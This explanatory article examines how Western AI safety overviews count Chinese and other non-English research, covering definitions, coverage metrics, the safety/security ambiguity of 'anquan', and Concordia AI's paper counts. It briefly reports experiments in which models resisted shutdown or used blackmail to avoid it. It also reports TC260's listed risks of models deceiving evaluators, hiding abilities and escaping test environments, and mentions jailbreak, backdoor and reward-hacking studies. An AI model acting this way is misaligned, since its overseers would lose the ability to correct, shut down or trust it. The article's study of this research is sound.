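# Chinese and Other Non-English AI Safety Research in Western Field Overviews

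## What counts as Chinese or non-English safety research?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, malicious use or goals that nobody intended. Researchers publish thousands of conference papers, journal articles, preprints, company reports and blog posts on it each year. No one can read them all, so most people learn about the field from field overviews, which are surveys, annual reviews, maps or publication counts that claim to describe AI safety research as a whole.

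Many well-known overviews of AI safety research are Western, meaning that teams mainly in North America, Britain or Europe write them in English. Researchers elsewhere also work on AI safety, and some of them publish in other languages. Chinese is the largest case because it is the most common language of academic publishing after English. A Western overview can miss Chinese work in two ways. Its compilers may leave out papers because they are written in Chinese, or they may overlook English papers by researchers in China. Searching in Chinese helps only with the first problem.

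### Field overviews and who uses them

Overviews come in roughly four kinds:

- A narrative survey is a long essay that sorts the literature under its authors' own headings. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, arranged the field around four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.
- An annual list of agendas groups a year's papers and posts by research programme. Arb Research compiles one, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, with about 800 links.
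- A map of organisations shows who works on what. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, from the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), does this for the companies that build the models.
- An automated publication count sorts papers in bulk by software. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), the team ran the titles and abstracts of 55,794 conference papers through a language model, which labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety.

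The compilers all collect candidates from a source list of databases, search terms, researchers, forums and links. A paper outside that list can't be included, however good it is. The IAPS team, for example, included a paper only if its title contained one of their search terms for arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, or the company's own website linked to it. When a reader pointed out missing papers, the team agreed that this was a limitation but declined to add them because ad hoc additions would have made the companies harder to compare. The conference count leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, and its compilers consider it a study of how safety enters mainstream AI research, not of the safety field as a whole.

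New researchers are the most obvious users. The Arb team wants its review to help them orient themselves, see their options and find people to talk to. Funders also have an interest. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the review. The International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the evidence by independent experts, is intended for governments. Australia's industry department, which hosts the report's *Second key update* (2025), says the update aims to support informed policymaking without recommending specific policies.

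None of these readers can easily see what is missing. The Arb team rightly cautions in its *Methodology* that the absence of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance, but a newcomer or grant officer who has only the list cannot act on that caution.

### Four properties of a paper

"Chinese safety research" can be defined by the language of the text, the country of the authors' institutions, the authors' nationality, or the language of the model or data under study. A paper often meets some of these criteria but not others.

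The language of the text seems the easiest criterion to check, but some papers are partly in Chinese and partly in English. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for classifying and grading the risks of systems like ChatGPT. Its full text is available only in Chinese, which makes it a Chinese-language paper, but the journal also prints the title and abstract in English. *From Human Mind to Artificial Intelligence* (Jin and Liu, 2025), on what psychology can offer to the alignment of AI with human values, also has an English title and abstract, and the English abstract is several times as long as the Chinese one.

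Whether such papers count as "non-English" depends on the definition used. The *Research Almanac* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project, is one of the automated counts with country tables. It covers only English-language research, and ETO's *Documentation* defines an English-language article as one with an English title or abstract. By that rule, both of these Chinese articles are English. They may still be missing from the Almanac because its underlying database holds relatively few Chinese-language publications. ETO asks readers to interpret its China figures especially carefully.

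Most counts classify papers by the country of the authors' institutions. A Chinese-affiliated paper has at least one author at an institution in China, whatever language the text is in. For example, most authors on the survey by Ji and colleagues work at Peking University in Beijing, but they posted it on arXiv in English, so Western readers don't need a translation. The survey also has co-authors at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California. Under ETO's rule, a paper counts once for every country on its author list, so this one would count for China, Britain and the United States, and anyone who adds up the country totals will count it more than once.

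"At least one author" is a generous test, and a stricter one can give a very different number. In the conference count, Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers if any affiliated author is enough, but on only 42 if the company must have led the work. Country counts would presumably fall in the same way, most of all for countries whose researchers often join projects led from elsewhere.

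Nationality is harder to determine because papers list authors' employers, not their nationalities. Analysts usually use the country where a person took their first degree. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, call this a rough proxy. It would count a Malaysian who took a first degree at Tsinghua University as Chinese. Their data cover AI research in general, not safety specifically, but they show a large gap between where researchers come from and where they work. Of the researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, 29% had Chinese origins by this measure, while only 11% worked at Chinese institutions. By 2022, the figures were nearly half and 28%.

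Much of the difference comes from people who moved to the United States and stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities. One of them was Yang Zhilin, who earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded the AI company Moonshot in 2023. A count by institution would put his doctoral papers under the United States and anything he publishes from Moonshot under China, even though his nationality did not change.

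The two measures may be converging. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70% of the researchers with Chinese first degrees remained in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. The measures still differ too much to use a figure for one in place of the other.

Research can also count as non-English because of the language of the model or data it studies. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules, in Swahili and six other African languages. GPT-4o refused 79% of the prompts in English and about 61% in the African languages. Part of that drop occurred because the model didn't understand the prompts, so the team added a separate label for replies that neither refused nor complied. This is certainly research about non-English AI safety,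 but the paper is in English, and its authors work at Mila and McGill University in Canada and at Microsoft. People in Nigeria wrote some of the original prompts, and native speakers adapted them for each language, but a count by affiliation would not include their contributions. Listing the paper would therefore improve an overview's coverage of African languages without adding any African institutions.

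Research written in Chinese can draw heavily on material from outside China. Jia and colleagues wrote in Chinese, but 40% of the 523 real incidents they analysed were American and 27% were Chinese. They searched for literature in international databases using English keywords. Only one of the 55 works in Jin and Liu's reference list is in Chinese.

Statistics about the languages studied are a poor guide to who does the research. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers and found that researchers studied English about ten times as often as Chinese. That ratio doesn't measure China's share of the research, because a team in Shanghai that tests a chatbot in English adds to the English count. Even the language studied can be hard to determine, since half of the papers that dealt only with English never named it.

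Careful people also confuse affiliation with nationality. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* refers to "China-affiliated authors", which is exactly what ETO counts. But the column notes in ETO's *AI safety* tables mention missing information about "author nationality", even though the numbers are based on authors' organisations. Anyone who takes the notes literally will think the row for China counts Chinese nationals.

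### Coverage rate and representation ratio

Suppose 6% of the papers in a Western overview are Chinese-affiliated. Whether that is low depends on how many papers the overview could have listed, and two measures make the comparison explicit.

The coverage rate is the share of a group's eligible papers that the overview includes:

coverage rate = the group's papers in the overview ÷ the group's eligible papers

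The representation ratio compares the group's share of the overview with its share of everything eligible:

representation ratio = the group's share of the overview ÷ the group's share of all eligible papers

A ratio of 1 means the group appears in proportion to its output, and a ratio below 1 means it is underrepresented. The ratio also equals the group's coverage rate divided by the coverage rate for all papers, and is often quicker to calculate this way.

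In an invented example, 600 of 2,000 eligible papers are Chinese-affiliated, and an overview lists 500 of the 2,000, including 30 Chinese-affiliated papers. The Chinese share of the overview is 30 ÷ 500, or 6%. The coverage rate is 30 ÷ 600, or 5%, for Chinese-affiliated papers and 500 ÷ 2,000, or 25%, for all papers. Chinese-affiliated papers make up 30% of the eligible papers, so their representation ratio is 6% ÷ 30%, or 0.2. At the overall coverage rate, the overview would have listed 150 Chinese-affiliated papers.

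Now keep the overview exactly as it is and change only the number of eligible Chinese-affiliated papers (still invented):

| Eligible Chinese-affiliated papers, out of 2,000 | Share of the overview | Coverage rate | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6% | 5% | 0.2 |
| 120 | 6% | 25% | 1.0 |
| 60 | 6% | 50% | 2.0 |

A 6% share of Chinese papers could be a severe shortfall, a fair reflection of the field or an overrepresentation, depending on how many eligible papers exist. A critic who points to a short list of Chinese papers and a defender who replies that China doesn't produce much both need a count of eligible papers to support their claims.

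The ratio of 0.2 somewhat understates the gap in the example because the overall rate of 25% includes the Chinese-affiliated papers. The overview covers 470 of the other 1,400 papers, or about 34%, so a paper with no Chinese affiliation is almost seven times as likely to appear as one with a Chinese affiliation.

The same arithmetic can separate the two omissions. Suppose 200 of the 600 papers are in Chinese only, and the overview lists none of them. All 30 listed papers then come from the 400 in English, a coverage rate of 7.5%. Excluding the Chinese-language papers raises the representation ratio only from 0.2 to 0.27. In this made-up case, language explains little of the shortfall, and translation would fix only the smaller problem.

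Deciding which papers are eligible is the hard part in practice. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* deliberately excludes work on misuse, policy and standards, regardless of who wrote it. If 400 of the 600 Chinese-affiliated papers in the example were on those topics, and none of the other papers were, 1,600 papers would remain eligible, 200 of them Chinese-affiliated. The ratio would rise to 0.48 without any change to the overview.

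Which figure is fairer depends on what the overview is being criticized for. Judging it by its own scope tests how well the compilers searched. Judging it by a broader definition of safety also tests their choice of scope. A scope that happens to exclude what Chinese researchers mostly work on can also be criticized, but that is a separate fault from careless searching. Chinese-language papers pose a further difficulty because *anquan* (安全), the natural search term, means both "safety" and "security".

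## Does the Chinese term for AI safety mean the same thing?

人工智能安全, the usual Chinese term for AI safety, can also mean AI security, because *anquan* (安全) covers both. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, separates the two senses for English readers. It defines safety as protection against harm that AI systems could cause, such as through accidents or misuse, and security as keeping attackers from compromising the systems themselves, such as by stealing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

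Safety and security overlap in English too. A jailbreak is a security problem because it is an attack on a model, and a safety problem because the answer it extracts may help someone build a weapon. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both in a single "Safety and Security" chapter, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But English speakers can still separate the two words. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Both names would be 人工智能安全研究所 in Chinese. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, mentions the change in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), its report on AI safety and security governance, and leaves the new name in English.

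*Anquan* is also used well beyond computing. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that a Politburo study session in February 2025 placed AI risks under "public security", alongside disaster prevention and production safety. The Chinese terms for "public security" and "production safety" both contain *anquan*.

Translators handle this ambiguity differently. Where the sense is unclear, Concordia writes "AI safety/security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, does the same for CAICT's work, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Others pick one word. The standards committee TC260 calls its main guidance the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in English, but a law firm's summary, Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, uses "security". DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a news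 item, has "safety" in the headline and "security" in the first sentence. A reader could easily take the two English names for two documents, or dismiss one as a cybersecurity rule.

The official English wording doesn't reliably separate safety from security either. TC260 puts stolen model weights and back doors in chips under "Inherent safety risks of AI", though by Concordia's definition both are security problems. A compiler therefore has to look at the topics such a document covers to decide whether it belongs in an overview.

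### What CAICT studies

CAICT helps set China's AI standards, tests Chinese models and drafts voluntary commitments for the industry. Much of its governance report is about faults and side effects of products already in use. In CAICT's own tests, language models hallucinated (produced false or unfounded statements) at rates above 10%, and models that also handle images or other media did so at rates above 30%. CAICT also discusses emotional dependence on chatbots, age discrimination in automated hiring, and junk content. For example, the news platform Jinri Toutiao blocked more than 930,000 low-quality AI-generated items in 2024.

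A shorter part of the report deals with loss of control. CAICT describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown in 84% of runs. It suggests that developers should mislead models about whether they are being tested, set traps that reveal hidden abilities, and monitor the models' reasoning. The topic would fit in a Western overview of technical research, but the overview could reasonably skip the report and list the original papers instead, because CAICT took both experiments and most of these suggestions from Western groups.

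CAICT's test results are a stronger candidate because they are new evidence. CAICT and an industry alliance run the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT describes under the headings of content security, data security and ethics. Content security means keeping prohibited material out of a system's output. The first edition, in April 2024, also tested for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but an update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination. Ding concluded that the scope had shrunk, but corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* after finding detailed tests of coding models in a separate CAICT report from November 2025.

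Those tests covered 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. According to AI Safety in China, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". An overview of frontier risks should include results like these, though they would be more useful if CAICT had named the models. Ding notes that CAICT anonymised most of what it reported.

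The November report also explains that CAICT sets priorities by weighing how severe a harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries rank as a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broadly human-level abilities, ranks as medium-low. CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

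### What TC260 includes

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 has issued a new version of its framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework is not binding, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators can judge companies against it, in an interview that 华侨网 reposted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said version 1.0 focused on flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use, and version 2.0 added wider effects on jobs and ethics. Version 3.0 pays more attention to agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

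TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers concerns that would be familiar to a Western reader. It makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles, and its risk list includes models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse a user's order to shut down. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get better scores. TC260 also warns that people can now misuse AI to launch complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language.

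Other entries would fit less easily in a Western safety overview. TC260 lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk because they could cut off access to chips and software. It also lists poor data labelling and inaccurate personal information. Several entries, including the one on jailbreaks, concern the output of "illegal information" (违法信息). Since Chinese rules restrict political speech, prompts for nerve-agent instructions and for an account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown could count as the same kind of attack.

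The table sorts the topics in these documents. The last column is a judgement based on the scopes that overviews set for themselves.

| Topic | CAICT's two reports | TC260's Framework 3.0 | Would a Western overview accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Shutdown resistance, deception | Shutdown refusal, deception of evaluators | Yes |
| Misuse | Attack code from coding models | Easier cyberattacks | Yes if it covers frontier risks; no if it excludes misuse, as the *Shallow review* does |
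| Attacks on models | Jailbreaks, poisoned data | Prompt injection, poisoned data | Usually, if the attack defeats safeguards |
| Product faults | Hallucination, bias | Hallucination, bias, poor labelling | Sometimes |
| System security and supply | Insecure software tools | Stolen weights, chip back doors, export controls | Mostly no |
| Content rules | Compliance with Chinese law and values | "Illegal information" | Rarely, except as a subject of criticism |

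A topic's presence on a list doesn't show how much officials care about it. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the launch, a CAC official named two weaknesses in current compliance work. One was the lack of routine testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards. The other was poor coordination on risks that span data security and privacy. He didn't mention loss of control, but that proves little because he was talking about compliance. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that misuse and control had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that the government had not yet settled its position on them. In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged both loss of control and biological risks from AI.

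### The case for leaving such work out

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, argues that Western researchers have been too quick to see agreement. He points to standards that the CAC released in March 2025, which require developers to test their models against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", including undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

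A model must pass the CAC's standards before its developer can legally launch it in China. Ten of the 17 companies that signed CAICT's voluntary safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the standards. Colville concludes that the pledge's English phrase "AI safety and security" probably means something close to what the standards require, with political security first.

He also asked the chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's cultural policy instead. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 would not assess Xi Jinping but readily assessed Donald Trump.

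CAICT's November report supports part of this criticism. It observed that foreign benchmarks emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Western compilers who suspect that a Chinese benchmark mostly measures compliance with content rules will often be right.

The complaint about product quality is less political. CAICT's 2026 evaluations include AI smartphones, the trustworthiness of development platforms and how autonomously AI can write code. These tests may be useful, but not all of them address the serious harms that safety overviews usually cover. Western companies also work on making chatbots more accurate, and an overview that listed all such work, Chinese and Western, would end up covering AI engineering in general.

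Colville notes that one recognised catastrophic risk of AI is that it could help authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion. On this view, an overview should include a political test bank as an example of that danger rather than leave it out.

### Why the whole category is too much to exclude

Leaving out everything labelled *anquan* is a problem because the same documents cover other risks. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia saw "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in the framework as early as version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside what they call the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that TC260 explicitly named "rogue replication", in which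 an AI system copies itself beyond human control, and help with weapons of mass destruction. The post compares these with the risks in Anthropic's safety policy.

This does not hold for everything TC260 publishes. As AI Safety in China points out, the committee's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies do not explicitly address frontier risks.

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot all failed the critics' political tests, but all three also work on safety. In September and October 2026, AI Safety in China covered Moonshot's limits on cyber offence, a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. An overview that excluded companies because their chatbots censor would omit this work.

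Western safety research also deals with what models may say, including tests for toxic language and for jailbreaks, such as the African-language benchmark TukaBench. According to Concordia, in 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, put a paper from ByteDance's Responsible AI team on its list of the year's best safety papers. The paper was about unlearning, or making a model forget things it learned in training. Concordia left ByteDance off its map of safety groups in China because researchers in the United States had done the relevant work, so the paper is an imperfect example of Chinese work gaining acceptance.

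Western lists of AI risks also include influence on people's beliefs. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding to the risks it tracks. *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework With New AI Risk Domains* lists harmful manipulation as one addition and describes it as models that could change beliefs and behaviour at scale. But protecting people from manipulation is very different from protecting a government from criticism.

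Political refusal also occurs in models from outside China. HRIC reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten leading models, some from outside China, and that they refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14% of those involving more permissive ones. This weakens the case for treating censorship as a purely Chinese problem, but it doesn't make the CAC's question bank safety research.

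Someone compiling an overview could ask whether a result would still matter if China's political content rules disappeared. CAICT's attack-code tests clearly would, but a test of whether a model calls Taiwan's democratisation separatist would matter only to people who study censorship.

Some work falls in between. FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab, tests both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. Concordia sensibly included it in its 2024 report, since readers can use the harmlessness results and ignore the rest. CAICT and the company Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on "sensitive" categories, which they called a new content security risk. The finding's relevance outside China depends on whether "sensitive" meant bomb-making or politics, so a compiler would need the list of categories before deciding.

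A paper's methods are harder to exclude from AI safety than its test questions. Chinese developers filter training data and test their models with hostile prompts to meet political rules, and Western developers use the same techniques to prevent other harms. A paper on making refusals harder to bypass could be valuable even if some of its test prompts are political.

### How scope changes the total

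Scope affects totals as well as representation ratios. Concordia's 2024 report left out most security topics and lethal autonomous weapons. Its paper database also covers only frontier models, meaning large general models and AI for scientific research. Concordia says this excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, looks especially scarce in the database partly because much of it uses smaller models.

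The criteria for inclusion can matter as much as the topic. Concordia listed 13 key safety groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, even though frontier safety papers were appearing more often, so the totals alone give a misleading picture of the field's growth. By the second list, Concordia had begun to require that each group have three such papers from the past year. Five groups dropped out, two at Tsinghua University were combined into one entry, and four new groups joined.

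An invented example shows the effect on a comparison between countries. Suppose researchers in China and in the West each publish 100 papers under a broad definition of safety:

| Topic | Chinese papers | Western papers | Chinese share if the count stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Jailbreaks and misuse | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| Hallucination and other faults | 30 | 30 | 44% |
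| Content rules | 30 | 10 | 50% |

The last column is cumulative. China's share doubles from the first row to the last because the scope widens. Each figure is defensible as long as the compiler states the scope and applies it to both sides.

Using a different scope for each country distorts the comparison. If a compiler counts everything labelled *anquan* in China but only the first two rows in the West, China's share rises to 100 out of 160, or 62.5%. If the compiler instead excludes Chinese hallucination papers as product quality work but keeps the Western ones, and leaves out content rules for both, the share falls to 40 out of 130, or about 31%.

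## How much safety research does China produce, and who has counted it?

Concordia AI keeps the main running count of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, which covers the risks of the most capable general models and of narrow models with dangerous uses, such as designing pathogens. It counted 57 papers in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Its average for mid-2023 was about six a month. Output has almost certainly grown a great deal, but it is harder to say exactly how much because the early figures are averages, the later ones seem to be for single months, and Concordia may have changed its counting rules in between.

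### Four reports since 2023

Concordia counts China's safety research in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports, published in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The first was about 160 pages long and was published under the organization's earlier name, Concordia Consulting. A forum user reposted its executive summary as *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. It covers domestic regulation, international diplomacy, technical research, experts' views, companies' own safety measures and public opinion. Concordia knew of no earlier report that had tried to survey AI safety in China as a whole. According to the summary, at least 13 notable labs had posted safety preprints in the previous year, but it doesn't give the number of papers.

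Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, wrote the 2024 edition, which updates the same six subjects in 107 slides. Concordia added an interactive companion website for 2026 and announced it in July in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

Many of the reports' readers are outside China. Tse gave the first edition to other attendees at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and the Tony Blair Institute. Concordia still briefs Western developers. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a Concordia delegation met technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. Researchers also use the reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), for example,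 cites the 2025 edition.

Only about a quarter of the 2024 slides cover technical research, and much of the rest concerns policy. The slides list eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of which focused on frontier safety. They also describe two expert drafts of a national AI law. Ng explained in the talk *AI Policy in China* that both drafts set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and exempt open-source AI from some rules. One entry covers a programme for which the National Natural Science Foundation of China offered 3 million yuan (about $400,000). Two of its six research directions concerned alignment and safety evaluation.

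An Ant Group executive claimed that nearly 20% of the technical staff on the company's large models worked on ethics, which the authors called difficult to verify. In a newspaper poll, 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control, but the authors cautioned that more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35 and that it was unclear what "loss of control" meant.

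### How Concordia decides what to count

In the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia built its list of papers and research groups in five steps:

1. It collected preprints and papers from April 2023 to May 2024 with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors".
2. It kept only those about frontier models.
3. It sorted them by research direction: alignment, robustness, systemic safety (wider risks such as cyberattacks and scientific misuse), evaluations, interpretability and other monitoring. It adapted these categories from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher.
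4. It noted the last two or three authors of each paper. Concordia calls them "anchor" authors because they probably guided the research.
5. It listed a group as a key safety research group if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more of the papers.

The phrase "substantial contribution" leaves room for judgement. Concordia's examples include work by Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing, and a paper by an international team that included a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Concordia also counted ByteDance's team in the United States as a key group.

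A count of Chinese-affiliated papers would therefore give a different total. It would leave out a ByteDance paper if all its authors worked in America, and it would add papers on which someone in China was only a minor co-author. A column in Jewish World Review describes Concordia's 2026 figures as papers published "in the country", which is another measure again, since Chinese researchers often post their papers on international preprint servers and some of their co-authors work abroad.

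The 2024 rules don't mention language, so a paper written in Chinese could qualify. But Concordia doesn't break down its total by language, so the total doesn't show how many papers a Western reader would need translated.

In 2023, Concordia reported that several Chinese labs had explored interpretability extensively, particularly in computer vision. Seven months later, it described interpretability research as relatively lacking. The later assessment covered only frontier models, which helps explain the apparent change in topics.

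The rule for key groups favours groups with one dominant senior researcher. If three professors in a group each guide two papers in a year, the group doesn't qualify despite its six papers. A group with only three papers qualifies if the same professor guided all of them. Joint papers can also count toward more than one group, since the last two or three authors may work at different universities.

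Concordia's paper database also does not cover all the safety work Chinese institutions do. Industry benchmarks and company risk reports may contain new evidence without being research papers. The 2024 report discusses such material in its chapters on policy and industry. A reader who looks only at the monthly total could miss work such as CAICT's tests of whether coding models would write attack code.

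### Growth from 2023 to 2026

The first two rows below come from the 2024 edition, and their dates are approximate. The last two come from EconoTimes's report on the 2026 edition.

| Period | Frontier safety papers | Type of figure | Key groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | About 6 a month | Seven-month average | 13, under a looser rule |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 a month | Six-month average | 11 |
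| June 2025 | Around 36 | Apparently one month | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | Apparently one month | 28 |

The increase from 36 to 57 is 58%, which matches the "roughly 60%" in the Jewish World Review column. Both figures come from Concordia, so the match is only a check on the reporting.

Comparing single months is risky because researchers often post preprints around conference deadlines, which can push a month well above or below the usual level. If a typical month in spring 2026 had 45 papers, the growth since June 2025 would be 25%, and output would still be three times the average in the 2024 edition. An unusual month can't plausibly explain the whole rise since 2023, although a broader definition of frontier safety could explain part of it. EconoTimes does not report whether Concordia kept the 2024 definition.

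Some of the growth may also come from researchers changing the models they study. Someone who worked on attacks against small image classifiers in 2022 would not have met Concordia's 2024 criteria, but would probably meet them by testing similar attacks on a large language model in 2025. This switch would increase the number of frontier safety papers without increasing the number of people working on robustness.

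The rise in key groups from 11 to 28 should also be read with care. The threshold is fixed at three papers, so more groups pass it as output grows, even if no new ones form. For example, if ten groups are each led by one professor who guides two papers a year, none is a key group. If each professor guides one more paper, all ten become key groups, although output has risen by only half.

Concordia's monthly figures also leave out the field's first years. Carnegie Endowment (2024) dates the first public concern about frontier safety among leading Chinese scientists to around 2020, when some also began technical research on ways to reduce the risks. The figures start about three years later, as the success of ChatGPT was drawing many more researchers to large language models.

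Concordia counts only Chinese work, so its figures can't show what share of the world's safety research China produces. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* ranks China second to the United States, but ETO defines safety differently from Concordia.

### Who does the research

Most of China's safety research comes from universities, which host 20 of the 28 key groups in the 2026 edition. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one paper in ten. The 2024 list was also mostly academic, with groups at Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, and most groups on it were in Beijing or Shanghai.

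Concordia tried to judge the quality of the 11 groups it listed in 2024 by their anchor authors' records. Six groups had an anchor author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major machine-learning conference. Seven had one on a Stanford list of the top 2% of scientists in each field by citations. Eight had at least one of these honours. Concordia concluded that the groups' future safety work was likely to be good, but acknowledged that the measures were incomplete and out of date. The honours could be for work on any topic, so they are better evidence that established scientists had taken up AI safety than that their safety papers were good.

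Shanghai AI Lab publishes safety research, develops its own language models, and helps set official priorities. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new safety group whose vice-chairs include officials from CAICT and the national computer emergency response centre. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for closer international cooperation, including possible mutual recognition of test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

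Leading Chinese companies have published safety test results for few of their models, in contrast to the large and growing number of university papers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results that could be matched to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and nine had such results by the time of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For 813 models, it found no safety disclosure. The companies may have tested some of these models privately, and a list going back to 2021 probably includes many that posed little risk.

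Independent safety groups seem to have far fewer resources than universities. Nick Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk in October 2026, described independent researchers as having "basically no money". According to EconoTimes, no available figures show how much they receive. Foreign charities can't simply fund these groups, because China's law on overseas NGOs requires the charities to register an office or work through a Chinese partner, whose bank account must handle any money for temporary projects. Being able to offer researchers a salary may partly explain the universities' large share.

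### What the papers study

The topics in the 2024 edition would be familiar to a Western safety researcher. Alignment was the most common research direction. In one preprint, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and the International Digital Economy Academy built on Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model to follow written principles. They created a library of safety guidelines and combined these with the model's prompts, hoping to improve on the usual broad instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

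In a robustness paper, researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI studied backdoors in agents, which are hidden flaws that leave a system behaving normally until a particular trigger appears. A shopping agent with a backdoor might choose an attacker's product whenever a user asks for a certain kind of item. The researchers tried several forms of the attack on agents that shop online or use software tools, and had substantial success.

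Work on misuse included a preprint from Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China about scientific AI, especially in chemistry. The team proposed a way to control the risk of misuse and built a set of adversarial tests to measure it.

Evaluations had changed the most since the first edition. In 2023, Concordia found that Chinese safety tests for language models did not focus on dangerous capabilities. By May 2024, Shanghai AI Lab had released SALAD-Bench, which includes more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harm, malware and psychological manipulation. Tianjin University's OpenEval tests for signs of power-seeking, self-awareness and cooperation with other AI systems. These benchmarks show that researchers' priorities in testing had shifted, but a model's answers to questions about power are weak evidence of how it would act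 if it had power.

Later papers reflect the shift towards models that reason and act on their own. *AI Safety in China #20* covers a study that found that reasoning models that handle both images and text are more vulnerable to jailbreaks. *AI Safety in China #21* covers Chinese papers on deception by AI systems. The Jewish World Review column, citing Concordia's 2026 report, describes a similar change in Chinese policy, with concern moving from what AI systems can say to what they can do.

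### How independent is Concordia?

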